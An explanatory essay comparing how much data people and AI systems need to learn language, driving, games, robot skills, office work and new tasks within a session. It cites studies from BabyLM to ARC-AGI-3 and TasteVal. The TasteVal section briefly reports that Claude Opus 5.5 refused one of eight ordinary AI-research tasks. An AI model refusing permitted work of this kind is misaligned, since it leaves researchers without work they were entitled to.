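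Grammar improved with more data even at this size. On Zorro, a test like BLiMP that uses words common in speech to children, GPT-2 averaged 55% when trained on data from one family and 67% when trained on all 20. GPT-BERT went from 58% to 67%. Knowledge of word meanings improved only a little, and everyday knowledge stayed at chance, 50%. When Feng and colleagues instead trained models on 10 to 200 million tokens of simulated parent-child conversations written by GPT-4, scores on all four tests rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of text. The gain in everyday knowledge is hard to interpret, since GPT-4 already had a great deal of knowledge about the world and its dialogues may contain more of it than real parents' do.

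Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different homes scored several points apart. Among the 175 transcript features the researchers examined, the best predictors of these scores included how strongly neighboring words depend on each other and how varied the grammar is. But they had only 25 sets of training text, so with 175 features some strong correlations would appear by chance. Retraining with different random numbers also often changed the scores by two or three points.

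The researchers also tested whether children learned words later if the models had trouble predicting them. The models' predictions were related to the ages at which children began to say words, but were no better a guide to those ages than a simple count of how often each word occurs.

### Why later words need fewer repetitions

All these studies measure what a model knows after a certain amount of text. In a 2026 study of word learning, Frank instead examines how the value of each new bit of language changes as learning proceeds. He starts from a familiar picture in which every word is a bucket, and a drop falls in each time a child hears the word. When the bucket is full, the child knows the word. Some words have bigger buckets because their meanings are more abstract or their sounds are harder.

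Frank turns the picture into a formula by giving each child an ability θ and each word a difficulty δ. The probability that the child says the word is

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)),

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Ability then grows with age:

θ = baseline + k × log(age / 18 months) + log(hours).

The baseline differs between children, and hours is fixed at 365 waking hours a month. The important number is the exponent k, which is greater than 1 if later drops are bigger. If k is 1, doubling a child's age doubles the odds that the child says a given word. The table uses a hypothetical word that a child has a 10% chance of saying at 18 months.

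| Age | Chance of saying the word if k = 1 | Chance if k = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 10% | 10% |
| 24 months | 13% | 78% |
| 30 months | 16% | 98% |

Frank's estimates of k for children, 10.6 to 13.3, come from five collections of checklists on which parents marked the words their children said. Each of the 1,841 children had at least three checklists, from different ages between 8 and 36 months. In the fitted model, k was above 1 for 99.5% of the children. The version with k fixed at 1 failed badly, because it could account for the data only by spreading the ages at which children learn the listed words from 5 months to 21 years.

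Frank then estimated how often a child has heard each word by the time half of children say it, using word frequencies from transcripts and an average of 561,000 words heard per month. Words that children learn later need far fewer repetitions. Later words also tend to be rarer, but that explains only part of the decline, since the version without acceleration uses the same frequencies and shows a much smaller decline. The trend is clearest for nouns. Age explains only 7% of the variation in the number of repetitions among action words and 3% among descriptive words.

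The comparison used GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters. Their largest training set was 24 million words, about what a three-year-old has heard. As a model trains, a word's surprisal, a measure of how improbable the word is under the model, falls along an S-shaped curve, and the steepness of that curve can be expressed in the same units as k. Frank measured the steepness both by following each model through a single training run and by training 180 separate models to the end on amounts of text from half a million to 24 million words. The second method is closer to comparing children of different ages. Both gave values near 1. The same S-curve method gave 10.2 and 8.2 for two of the English-speaking groups of children, so the method of estimation doesn't explain the difference.

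At both 1 million and 20 million words, doubling the text removed about a fifth of the models' error that more text could still remove. Children gained more from additional language as they grew. If they learned like these models, a preschooler would need about as many repetitions to learn a new word as a toddler does.

Frank suggests that the increase happens both because children's memory and processing speed improve and because the words they already know help them work out new ones. The data can't separate these two causes. The longer form of the equation includes how much speech a child hears, but it assumes that hearing twice as much at the same age only doubles the odds of saying a word. Being twice as old multiplies the odds by about 4,000 if k is 12. The model therefore assumes that the acceleration comes with age, which brings both more experience and a more mature brain. Comparing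 children of the same age who hear very different amounts of speech would help separate the effects of experience and maturation.

Other limits concern the measurements. Parents reported which words their children said, so a toddler who understands "spoon" but can't pronounce it counts as not knowing it, and improvements in pronunciation look like improvements in word learning. Most children had too few checklists for a reliable estimate of their own k, so the result applies only to groups. Frank also didn't change what any child heard to see whether it made a difference. On the machine side, GPT-2 is a small design from 2019, and 24 million words is too few for in-context learning to develop. A larger model that has read trillions of words can use a new word after seeing it once in a prompt, an ability these experiments couldn't measure.

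## Learning skills by practice: driving, games and robots

A child picks up words from other people's speech, but learning to drive or handle tools takes practice, in which the learner acts, sees what happens and adjusts. Some of the largest gaps in sample efficiency between people and machines are in skills learned by practice, though in some comparisons a machine beat a person after the same number of hours.

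### Driving

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Many US states require 50 hours, but either amount is small compared with how much Waymo's driverless taxis have driven. They had covered more than 270 million miles by June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). In October, the head of Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, put the total above 300 million, as reported in 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

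Tesla's totals are larger, but they count miles driven under the owner's supervision. More than a million customer cars have Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates while the owner watches the road. Carscoops reports that these cars have driven over 10 billion miles with it. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy more recently claimed 12 billion, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*. Tesla's robotaxis had covered only 10 million autonomous miles by December 2026, and Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether that figure included supervised driving.

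Elluswamy also said that Tesla had trained on more than 1,000 lifetimes of driving. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers about 800,000 miles, so 1,000 lifetimes would be 800 million miles, or 7% of the fleet's total. The table converts miles to hours at 30 miles an hour and assumes that a 16-year-old has been awake for 14 hours a day since birth, or about 82,000 hours in total.

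| Count | Miles | Hours | Times 20 hours of practice | Times 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 300 million | 10 million | 500,000 | 120 |
| Tesla, 1,000 lifetimes | 800 million | 27 million | 1.3 million | 330 |
| Tesla, all FSD driving | 12 billion | 400 million | 20 million | 4,900 |

Patel claims that the companies needed at least three to four orders of magnitude more data than a teenager, even counting the teenager's whole life. The total for Tesla's fleet fits that claim. Waymo's road miles amount to only about two orders of magnitude more data than a teenager's waking life, or three if roughly 2 billion simulated miles are included.

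Waymo (2026) reported in February 2026 that it had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads and "billions" in virtual worlds. Its newest simulator builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge collection of videos to generate scenes that a user can move through. Waymo trained it further to produce readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Engineers can simulate a tornado or an elephant in the road, or replay a real drive to see what would have happened if the car hadn't yielded. Counts of miles don't include the videos used to train Genie 3, although those videos supply some of the general experience that a teenager brings to the first driving lesson.

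The totals are also a poor measure of how much driving the systems needed. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, after roughly 20 million miles on public roads, so most of its driverless miles came after its system could already drive. Electrek warns that not all data is equal, which suggests that a system learns very little from an uneventful commute. Tesla evidently couldn't predict its own sample efficiency. Electrek recalls that Elon Musk once indicated 6 billion miles would be enough, before the target moved to 10 billion.

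The target performance differs too. A teenager with 20 hours of practice is a poor driver by adult standards, while Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But the cars can still fail in situations most new drivers would handle. In November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around the police cars holding back traffic.

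Steven Byrnes, who objected to discounting AlphaZero's games of self-play, has suggested a fairer comparison, in which a general learning program gets 18 years' worth of virtual worlds, videos and books, and then 30 hours in a car. He argues that if any existing program could learn to drive this way, someone would have done it, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla do. One reply is that such a program might be too big for a car's computer. That would keep it out of a commercial robotaxi, but researchers could still test the idea by running the program in a data center.

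### StarCraft and Atari

In StarCraft II, players build armies and fight in real time, and a person can become competitive in well under a year. AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2019, began by imitating 971,000 human games, or roughly 18 years of play at about ten minutes per game. It then played against versions of itself for 44 days and reached Grandmaster, the game's top league.

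In that second stage, twelve programs trained side by side, each taking in roughly 25,000 new steps a second. Each step covered about 0.37 seconds of play, so over 44 days the programs played about 13,300 years in total, or about 1,100 years each. Only three of the 12 were main players, one for each of the game's factions. The others mostly served to expose the main players' weaknesses. A professional who trains ten hours a day for ten years gets about four years of play, so each program had more than 250 times as much.

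DeepMind had little reason to limit its StarCraft program's practice, because many copies of the game can run at once. The Atari 100k test limits programs to two hours of play on each of 26 games. The human scores come from a professional games tester who also had about two hours to practice each game, so this is one of the few comparisons where both sides get the same amount of practice. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the strongest programs.

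EfficientZero V2 starts by learning a model of the game. One network turns the screen into a list of numbers that describes the current state. A second network takes that state and a possible action and predicts the next state and any points scored. Most moves earn no points, so points alone would teach the networks very little. Training therefore also pushes the predicted next state to match the one computed from the real next screen, so the networks can learn from every frame.

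The program then uses this model to plan. Before each move, it picks some candidate actions and predicts what would follow from each. It drops the less promising candidates and uses its remaining computation to examine the others further. It uses the results to choose its move and to train a separate network to propose good moves from the start.

It also reuses old experience. A recording from early in training shows what happened when the program played badly, so the points that followed are a poor guide to how good the position was. EfficientZero V2 goes back to the position and plays it forward in imagination with its current skill. Each imagined continuation gives an estimate

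V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴv,

where the r's are the predicted points at each step, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less, and v is the program's guess at the value of the position where the continuation stops, H steps ahead. The program averages several such estimates. Errors in the model would spoil them, so early in training, and for recent recordings, it uses the points it really scored.

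Wang and colleagues scale the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is the human tester's score. EfficientZero V2's results are uneven across the 26 games. Its mean score is 2.43 but its median is 1.29, and it beats the tester on 15 games.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | EfficientZero V2 | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
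| Q*bert | 164 | 13,455 | 16,058 | 1.2 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

Breakout and Demon Attack contribute more than a third of the total behind the average. Both reward quick reactions and give points constantly. In Private Eye, the player is a detective who must search a city for clues, and in Freeway, a chicken gets a point only after crossing ten lanes of traffic. A program that never scores by luck has no success to learn from, and its model can't predict a reward that is missing from its data. On nine of the games, the tester outscored all the programs that Wang and colleagues compare. The tester could guess that a detective should look for clues. Experiments that remove such familiar cues from a game show how much people rely on them.

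The claim of "super-human performance" within two hours of play holds for the average score and for most of the games, but the program's sample efficiency depends heavily on how often a game gives points.

### Minecraft and imagined practice

Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes many stages, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe and digging deep underground. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to find one from scratch, without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks. Every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play at 20 steps a second. Experienced players need around 20 minutes, but they already know the game, so this shouldn't count as learning time.

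Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played Minecraft itself during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it 2,500 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It first learned to predict how the picture changes after each action, and this learned model served as a simulator of the game. It then learned to imitate the players, and finally practiced by trial and reward inside the simulator. It was the first program to learn to obtain diamonds purely from recordings, though it succeeded in under 1% of its attempts. It also did much better than an earlier OpenAI program that had learned from 100 times as much data.

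Practice in the simulator accounts for part of that improvement, since versions of Dreamer 4 that only imitated the players were less successful and less reliable. The simulator also needed few labeled recordings. When trained on all 2,500 hours of video but given the mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of them, it learned most of what it would have learned about the effects of actions with labels for every hour.

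Dreamer 4 used more hours of play than DreamerV3, but the hours aren't equivalent, because Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people who knew where to find diamonds. It started with examples of the kind of exploration that EfficientZero V2 lacked in Private Eye, whereas DreamerV3 had to discover each step by itself.

Imagined practice reduces the number of real samples a program needs but increases the total amount of practice. On a set of simulated robot tasks, EfficientZero V2 considers 32 imagined states before each move. A run of 100,000 real moves therefore involves at least 3.2 million imagined ones, not counting any from re-evaluating old recordings. The program is very efficient if only real moves count as samples, but it needs over 30 times as many samples if imagined moves are included.

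As with AlphaZero's games of self-play, the count of real miles is enough for an engineer who is short of real data, but a comparison with people needs the simulated miles too. Counting the left turns that a learner driver rehearses in her head would add only modestly to her 20 hours, whereas Waymo's simulated miles outnumber its real ones many times over.

AlphaStar shows how much the choice can matter. It played its 13,300 years of matches in the real StarCraft program, so they count as real samples. If DeepMind had first trained a model of StarCraft on a few years of games and run the matches inside that model, AlphaStar would have looked thousands of times more sample-efficient after the same amount of practice.

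### Robots

Patel writes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but that robots still can't do complex, open-ended work by themselves, even though companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations. He gives no source for either figure. Individual robot models seem to be trained on fewer hours. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained its π0 model in 2024 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, and in late 2025 another company, Generalist AI, reported using more than 270,000. If a person needs five hours, these totals are about 2,000 and more than 54,000 times as much.

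As with driving, these ratios compare a model learning a task from scratch with a person adding one skill to many they already have. Someone operating a robot arm already knows how to handle a mug and only has to learn how the controls move the arm, whereas the robot model has to learn from its data how to grip the mug.

A closer comparison is the data that a trained robot model needs to learn one more task. π0 needed about 5 hours of demonstrations for the simplest new tasks and 100 or more for the hardest. A person also needs roughly 5 hours to get used to the robot's controls, but can then usually attempt a new task immediately.

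Robots that learn by trial and reward vary even more in how much practice they need. Wang and colleagues cite a controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of many shapes with a robot hand and a camera. Yet a four-legged robot running an earlier version of Dreamer learned to stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator or demonstrations. Walking gives constant feedback, because every small movement forward counts as progress, and the robot had to handle only one body and one floor. EfficientZero V2's results on simulated bodies also vary by task. Learning from images with at most 200,000 interactions, it averages 726 out of a possible 1,000 points across 20 tasks, but scores only 206 at making a one-legged robot hop.

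A language model can train on text that people wrote for other reasons, but hardly anyone records the forces and joint angles involved in folding a shirt. A company has to pay people to produce such data in real time, or hope that a simulator models friction and cloth accurately enough. Low sample efficiency is therefore a bigger problem in robotics than in games, where a thousand copies of the game can run overnight.

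### Office skills

Developers spend heavily to teach language models office work, even though the models can practice it on ordinary computers. Patel points to job listings from Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply training data. The companies seek specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic merger reviews and consultants to draft market research. For each skill, hundreds of experts write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up rubrics for grading the model's work. The suppliers together earn billions of dollars a year.

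The number of attempts follows from how the training works. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and a checking program or another model gives each attempt a reward r. The method then computes

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task. The table shows the chance of at least one success in a group.

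| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 63% |

A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries would therefore learn nothing from most groups of 256. The experts matter so much because the model first learns to imitate their worked examples, which raises its chance of success enough for it to learn from trial and reward. Patel's figure of hundreds to thousands of attempts per task may be somewhat high as a general rule. DeepSeek, which introduced GRPO in 2024, used 64 attempts per question in its original experiments, which is still far more than a student would make.

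Each attempt also teaches the model very little. A long report might run to 10,000 tokens, but a pass-or-fail grade on it carries at most one bit of information. If the model passes 1% of the time, the grade carries about 0.08 bits on average. The grade also doesn't show which paragraph was wrong. A trainee who hands in a bad report is usually told what the problem is, for example that the totals don't match the appendix, and can fix it after one attempt. Rubrics help by grading parts of the work separately, but an expert has to write them first.

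Patel argues that developers can afford this inefficiency because they train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions, whereas a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never start work. Spreading the cost works for tasks that many customers share, but one firm's unusual filing system may have too few users to justify paying the experts.

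Imagined practice plays only a small part in this training so far. Models can easily do real practice in coding and mathematics, for example by running their code and seeing whether the tests pass, so a learned simulator would add errors and save little effort. But a real client can't answer the same email a thousand times, so developers have started to use simulated people, as Moonshot AI did when it trained Kimi K2 to use software tools for invented users. Such practice is highly efficient in its use of real clients' time, since it takes none, but the model may still need thousands of conversations to learn what a new employee would pick up from a few.

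## Learning within a session from examples and trials

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts partly because each one changes the weights only slightly. But a trained model can learn a task from its prompt within seconds, without changing its weights. On some tests of this in-context learning, the best models now need less experience than people do.

### How a fixed model adapts

A language model computes each new token from all the text before it. The weights fix the steps of that computation, and the text is the input. In a step called attention, the model compares the current token with every earlier one and draws information from those that match best. An extra example in the prompt therefore changes the output without changing any weights.

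The simplest circuit that learns this way is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. If a story introduces a character named Vorlane Pitt and the model later reads "Vorlane" again, the induction head finds the earlier "Vorlane" and makes the word that followed it, "Pitt", more likely to come next, so the model has learned the name from one example.

GPT-3 made learning from examples in the prompt widely known in 2020. It solved 34% of three-digit addition problems with no worked examples, 66% with one and 80% with a few dozen. Researchers still disagree about what the examples do.

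Models may sometimes use the examples in a prompt only to recognize a task they already know, but large models can evidently also learn something that contradicts their training. When Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct answers in prompts with random ones, so that an angry film review might be labeled "positive", accuracy fell only slightly. But when Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels consistently, large models learned to give the reversed answers, while small ones mostly kept to the usual meanings.

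Xie and colleagues (2022) proposed that the model does something close to Bayesian updating. It starts with a probability for each task it might face and revises these as it reads:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(example 1 | task) × P(example 2 | task) × …

If the odds against a task start at 1,000 to 1 and each example is ten times as likely under that task as under the alternatives, the odds are even after three examples and 100 to 1 in favor after five. On this account, a handful of examples is enough because pretraining has already supplied the list of tasks and their initial probabilities. Recognizing a known task is then the case where one candidate quickly gets nearly all the probability.

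Another account is that attention carries out something like gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. Take a prompt with number pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and a new x whose y the model must predict. A rule y = wx that starts at w = 0 and takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, predicts

y = η(y₁x₁x + y₂x₂x + …).

A simplified attention layer can compute the same sum directly. It multiplies the new x by each earlier x to measure how well they match, then adds up the earlier answers, weighted by the match. If the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and η is 0.2, both methods predict 6 for x = 3. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed that such layers learn this solution when trained on many problems of this kind. The order of the examples doesn't affect the sum, but it can considerably change the answers that full-size language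 models give.

The last two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because gradient descent is a procedure and Bayesian updating describes the result that a good procedure would approximate. Raventós and colleagues (2023) found that the behavior depends on the training. They trained small networks on tasks drawn from a fixed pool. With a small pool, the networks acted like a Bayesian who considers only the tasks in the pool. Once the pool was large enough, they could also solve tasks outside it. It is uncertain how far such results apply to frontier models, which may well use several methods at once.

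### One grammar book

To compare fairly how people and models learn from a small amount of data, researchers need a skill that is new to both. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. Tanzer and colleagues (2023) used it for a translation test called Machine Translation from One Book. The person or model gets a Kalamang grammar book, a word list and 375 sentences with their English translations. Many models couldn't fit the whole book in a prompt, so the test also includes selections of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, as *Cartridges* (2025) describes.

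The usual score, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a correct one. The human score comes from one of the researchers, who learned Kalamang from the same materials. In April 2025, Meta published the scores for Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model than Llama 4 Scout.

| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 51.6 | 57.0 |
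| Best model in 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, half the book | 46.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, whole book | 46.7 | 50.8 |

The person did better in both directions, though not by much against Maverick. A single learner with a background in linguistics is a weak baseline. Maverick is also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may well have caught up with the person.

Similar scores can also come from different ways of learning. The grammar explains, for instance, that adding *-et* to *leng*, "village", gives *lenget*, "villager". A reader can apply such a rule to words the book never mentions. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tested whether models do this by separating the book's explanations from its translated example sentences. Nearly all the benefit came from the example sentences. The models had apparently learned Kalamang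 more by matching phrases than by studying its grammar.

### Unfamiliar games

Unlike a learner who is given a grammar book, a player of the puzzle games in *ARC-AGI-3* has to find out by trial what the controls do and what the goal is. The games count the player's actions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and a click. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

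The ARC Prize Foundation had ten members of the public try each game once, and kept only games that at least two of them finished. Successful attempts took a median of eight minutes. For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A model that completes the level in a actions gets

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

*VISTA* (2026) sets out this version of the formula, which the official scoring program uses. The formula printed in the ARC-AGI-3 paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores up to 132%, although the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum.

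If people need 20 actions to complete a level, a model that needs 20 scores 100%, one that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 4%. The test stops a model that uses more than five times the human number. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so using few actions on the early levels can't make up for failing the late ones.

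The final percentage therefore isn't a ratio of sample efficiencies. A score of 50% could come from a model that finished every level with 1.4 times as many actions as people took, or from one that matched people on some levels and failed the rest.

In March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. A model that completed only the tutorial level of each five-level game, in as many actions as a person, would have scored 6.7%, so these models were failing many of the tutorials, using several times as many actions as people, or both. By November, models had nearly solved the test.

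| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79–81% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Fable 5.2's standard score as 79%, while *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2%. The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the setup. The setup was presumably the adapted one, since *Results* lists the adapted scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

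The two setups differ in what the model retains. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The Decoder attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the loss of its reasoning after every action. The adapted setup keeps that reasoning and summarizes old material when the session gets long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no frontier model had completed more than the first level in the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two memory settings on.

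The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking on their previous move. The standard setup is more useful for comparing models from different developers because it gives them all the same interface.

The action counts are more informative than the scores. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the adapted setup, and 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even once they could finish the games, but a model that has worked out the rules generally plays about as efficiently as people. Astra recorded the rules and its plans in its own compact notation, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

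Astra uses fewer actions than a human player but costs more. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, compared with about $13 for a human player. Astra gets more out of each action partly by doing a lot of computation between actions, which the score doesn't count.

It is also unclear how new the games still were to the models. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that developers had trained their models on puzzles like those in the earlier ARC tests, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3's reasoning, which used the tests' usual number code for colors although the prompt never mentioned the code. Models could also have been trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, which has had public sample games since July 2025. The private games that determine the official score use different mechanics from the public ones, so memorized solutions are useless. But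 a model that had practiced on many thousands of similar games could have learned how such games tend to work. Its low action count would then partly reflect a strong prior, as it does for a person who grew up playing video games.

### Research experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how quickly models learn from experiments whose outcome, unlike the solution to a puzzle game, nobody knows in advance. It has eight open-ended tasks from AI research, such as choosing pretraining data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results. Claude Opus 4.8 always writes and runs the code, so differences in programming skill between the tested models matter little. Each attempt gets at most 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor common in AI training.

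Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each task, and gave them the same coding assistant and limits. The experts had 4 to 16 paid hours beforehand to read up on the field. The best expert attempt at each task became the standard for that task.

Here, one sample is an hour of computing time for experiments. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a given score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one task, so the average covers the other seven. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

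The multiplier probably exaggerates differences. It compares how long two attempts took to reach the weaker one's final score, but counts all 40 hours for the weaker attempt even if it reached that score after 25. If the stronger attempt reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2 instead of 1.25. On the other hand, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the average of several attempts by each model with the best attempt by any expert, which favors the experts.

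Measured by final score, ignoring computing time, the models' performance relative to the experts has doubled every 14.6 months rather than every three, with no sign of speeding up. The score rises slowly late in a project, so a small advantage in quality can be worth many hours of experiments.

The models still judged evidence worse than the best experts did. Those experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the experts' submissions did either. Faisal reports that the next ARC test, planned for early 2027, will focus on tasks that require new ideas.

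TasteVal's tasks also give unusually clear feedback, since the researcher can check a reliable score after every experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts it was compared with had seen their scores. Still, it fits the general pattern that models learn fastest where someone has already defined success.

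As in the puzzle games, extra thinking can replace some experience. One version of Opus 5 had to keep reasoning while its experiments ran. It predicted results and wrote down when it would abandon an experiment. It was about 1.4 times as efficient with computing time as the ordinary version, although the uncertainty is large enough that the true gain could be zero, and it cost 53% more. Even so, models are much cheaper than experts on these tasks. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

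### Long sessions and lost lessons

A person who has worked out a puzzle game still knows it the next day, but what a model learns about the game in one session doesn't carry over to the next unless someone stores it, for example in a memory file. If 1,000 users explain the same filing system to a model, it has to learn the system 1,000 times.

The length of a session is limited too. A screen of ARC-AGI-3 has 4,096 cells. At one token per cell, a model that can hold a million tokens has room for about 240 screens, and a player who makes a few hundred moves will see more screens than that. Software can summarize or drop older material, but it may lose a detail that matters later. The first year of an office job is far too long for one session. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, 2,000 working hours come to 4 million words, or over 5 million tokens, without counting anything the employee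 sees or does.

Models also use long texts less reliably than short ones. In early 2025, Modarressi and colleagues hid a fact in a long text and asked a question that shared no words with it, so the model couldn't find the fact by matching terms. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% on short texts to 70% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the length it could accept. Maverick translated into Kalamang worse with the whole book than with half of it. Newer models handle much longer texts, but GPT-6 Astra still did better when software summarized its history.

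Learning from a few examples depends on an enormous amount of earlier training, and the BabyLM models had too little to learn this way reliably. In the Kalamang test, the person and the model learned from the same book, but Meta had already trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens, roughly 40,000 times as much language as a well-read 20-year-old has encountered.

The count that ignores pretraining is the right one for predicting how soon a released model will master a new task or pick up a new habit, because pretraining is already done. Judging whether the model's way of learning is as good as the brain's requires including the trillions of tokens the model was trained on, as well as the person's childhood of seeing, hearing and handling things and whatever evolution contributed. An employer choosing between a model and a new hire needs a test that lasts for months and measures how much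 each still knows at the end.

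## Why people need less data: the explanations tested

A trained model learns new tasks quickly because it has already seen trillions of tokens. People also learn new tasks quickly, but after far less language, and researchers disagree about why. In his 2023 comparison, Frank offered three explanations that could all be true: people are born with brains shaped by evolution, their senses supply much more than words, and children learn language by taking part in conversations. Other writers add that the brain replays its experiences and is bigger than any model.

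Frank also warned that unequal tests may exaggerate the gap, since psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of help, while developers give models hard tasks. But adults also pass most of the tests given to models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 29,000 times as much language as a well-read 20-year-old has encountered, so a good explanation has to account for a sizable part of that difference.

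### Familiar cues in a video game

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much players rely on what they already know. In the study's game, a character must fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and a pink monster. Players got no instructions. The researchers made versions that each hid or changed one kind of familiar cue but kept the same shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

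| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Objects become plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects get misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders also all look different from one another | 7.6 | 14.8 |
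| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the hardest version, players wandered almost at random. So many gave up before finishing that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing. The true average time to finish is therefore probably above 20 minutes.

The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues compared people with a program on a smaller game. People finished it in about 3,000 actions, or about 6,500 when new graphics hid what the objects were. A program that started from scratch and sought out situations it couldn't predict needed about 4 million actions with either set of graphics. In further tests, the program slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network processes a pattern the same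 way wherever it appears on the screen.

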